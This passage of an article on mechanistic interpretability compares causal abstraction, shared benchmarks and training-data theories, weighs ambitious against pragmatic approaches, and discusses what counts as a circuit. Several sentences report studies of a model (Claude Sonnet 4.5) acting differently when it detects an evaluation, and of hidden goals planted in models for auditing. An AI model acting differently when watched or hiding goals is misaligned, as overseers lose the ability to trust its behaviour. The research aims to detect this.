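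A similar separation between prediction and cause appeared in 79 small language models trained to turn English statements into questions. For example, "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" becomes "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" In the training sentences, the first auxiliary verb was also the main one, so a model could learn to move either. The presence of attention heads that attended to the main auxiliary predicted which models would move it in new sentences, but disabling those heads barely changed the models' behaviour.

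Causal evidence can still help with prediction. Li and colleagues cite *Internal causal mechanisms robustly predict language model out-of-distribution behaviors* (2025), in which Huang and colleagues found that features with a causal role on familiar inputs predicted errors in simulations of unfamiliar conditions better than features without one. A causal role can make a feature a better predictor, even though prediction doesn't require one. Li and colleagues also describe a 2026 study of a counting task, in which Gurnee and colleagues used attention patterns to devise a "visual illusion" that exposed a specific failure.

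The bracket experiment is good evidence that researchers can read something about future behaviour from a model's internals. However, the experimenters knew the possible rules in advance and could compare hundreds of models, which nobody can do with a frontier system. Relying on a sign with no causal role is also risky, because a change in training might remove the sign without changing the rule. For later checkpoints, the most relevant evidence is still Dong's forecasts of induction heads, which depend on a circuit researchers had already described.

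### How the proposals compare

| Requirement | Causal abstraction | Shared benchmarks and criteria | Theories based on training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation between units | Partly: neurons and features are alternative coordinates, but overlapping features cause problems | No: scores rank units without translating them | Partly: one equation covers several methods, on simple sentences |
| Rule for the same mechanism | Partly: one algorithm can fit two networks, but flexible maps can fit false ones | No: circuits with equal scores may work differently | No |
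| What is left unexplained | Partly: accuracy gives the size of the gap, and sorting inputs can help locate it | Partly: measures of recovery and completeness | No |
| Training to mechanism to behaviour | No: it describes fixed weights | No | Partly: changing the data changed what formed, mainly in small networks |
| New inputs and later checkpoints | Partly: causal features helped predict errors | Partly: one contest tests prediction, but entrants can win without a mechanism | Partly: forecasts of when induction heads form |
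| Transfer across architectures | Partly: the definition is general, but each network needs its own alignment | Little: MIB uses only transformers | Little: the theories of circuit formation rely mostly on transformers and toy networks |
| Cost at large scale | High: researchers must propose and locate each variable | Mixed: some circuit searches are fast, but testing all five criteria is expensive | High: testing a theory may take many training runs |

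None of the proposals fully meets any requirement. Together they partly meet almost all of the requirements, but the partial results are about different tasks and models, so they don't form a framework. For example, Dong can forecast when an induction head will form in a Pythia model, but the forecast doesn't identify an algorithm that someone could test with interchange interventions. Combining the forecast with such a test would require predicting the algorithm's variables as well as when they appear.

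### Whether one framework is worth seeking

Leo Gao argued in 2025 for seeking a complete mechanistic understanding, an approach that Barez and colleagues call ambitious interpretability. The best argument for it is that a dangerous tendency could lie in any unexplained part of a model, so partial understanding can't rule one out. Gao wants researchers to start with loose measures of faithfulness, improve their methods until they score well, and then adopt stricter measures.

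The usual reply is that complete understanding takes too many resources and is too far away. Gao accepts that current tools fall well short. Nanda also worries about what neurons mean in combination. Hindustan Times gives the deliberately odd example of a neuron for pointed objects that becomes part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a representation of socks. Such combinations make complete understanding harder to reach, but they also support Gao's reason for wanting it.

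Ambitious interpretability depends on the assumption that people can understand the algorithms a network uses when it generalises. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this conjecture the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, and they think mechanistic interpretability can't succeed if the conjecture is false. Cammarata's claim that neurons are mostly readable would be encouraging if it held up. In thezvi's summary of the reactions, some people took the claim to mean that mechanistic interpretability was "all but solved", but thezvi concludes that it doesn't show this. Nearly half of the small networks trained on S₅ did the task perfectly in ways that the best available account did not describe, which is a reason for caution.

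In 2025 Nanda and other members of Google DeepMind's interpretability team argued for a pragmatic approach. As Barez and colleagues describe it, researchers should choose tasks they can measure today that resemble the problems of future systems, then use whatever method works, even one that ignores a model's internals. The main advantage is that a team finds out quickly whether its method helps.

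Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, behaved differently when it detected signs of an evaluation. Researchers suppressed this awareness with a steering vector to examine how the model behaved without it, although they had not fully explained the mechanism. In another case, researchers gave a model a hidden goal and asked teams who didn't know the goal to find it, which let them compare the teams' techniques.

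Proponents of ambitious interpretability reply that success on a proxy task may not carry over to the real problem. For example, a goal that researchers plant by fine-tuning may be easier to find than one that forms during ordinary training. The pragmatic approach also does little to explain emergence, because a team can steer a behaviour without learning why it appeared. This criticism is fair only for work that claims to explain emergence, which pragmatic work mostly does not.

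Barez and colleagues conclude that none of their six research orientations is best for every purpose, and that researchers can combine them. Someone who wants to suppress a behaviour soon needs a different explanation from someone who wants to know why it formed. Li and colleagues also hold that fully understanding a model requires several levels of analysis.

The strongest objection to pluralism is that different explanations of one network still have to be consistent with each other. If Wu and colleagues had not merged and tested the representation-theory and coset accounts of group operations, they could easily have remained two perspectives on the same thing. A common set of tests and translations that allows several explanations therefore seems a better goal than a single explanation for every purpose. A pragmatist could ignore translation and the rule for sameness, but would still need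 explanations that make predictions and can be produced with reasonable resources.

### An unclear account of computation

Translating between explanations assumes that researchers know what it means for a network to carry out a computation. *Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2026), a LessWrong essay, argues that the field lacks a clear account of this. The author started from a Darwinian picture, in which circuits compete and gradient descent selects among them, and expected that someone would only need to formalise where one circuit ends and another begins. But the picture's predictions vary greatly with what counts as a circuit, so the author now considers defining a circuit the main problem.

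*Pondering computation in the real world* similarly argues that the concept of "mechanism" is too imprecise, and that researchers take for granted the relation between physical mechanisms and the information they are supposed to carry.

CarolusRenniusVitellius suggests looking for parts that training selects together and treating those as a circuit. The network that adds modulo 113 fits this idea well. Weight decay removed the memorised solution while the Fourier circuit survived, so the two count as separate units. Shared parts are harder to classify. GPT-2 small uses induction heads to identify indirect objects, and if further training removed that ability, the heads might survive because they also help with copying. The author describes the proposal as incomplete.

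Causal abstraction judges an explanation by whether interventions on it have the same effects as matching interventions on the network. Flexible maps between the two allow false matches, such as the carry feature in Llama 3.1 8B. Training history might help to exclude these. In a model with public checkpoints, researchers could look for a similar feature, with one direction that separates the sums and another that changes the answer. They could then test whether the network's own connection between these directions grew stronger as it learned to add. If it never did, the link probably came from the map.
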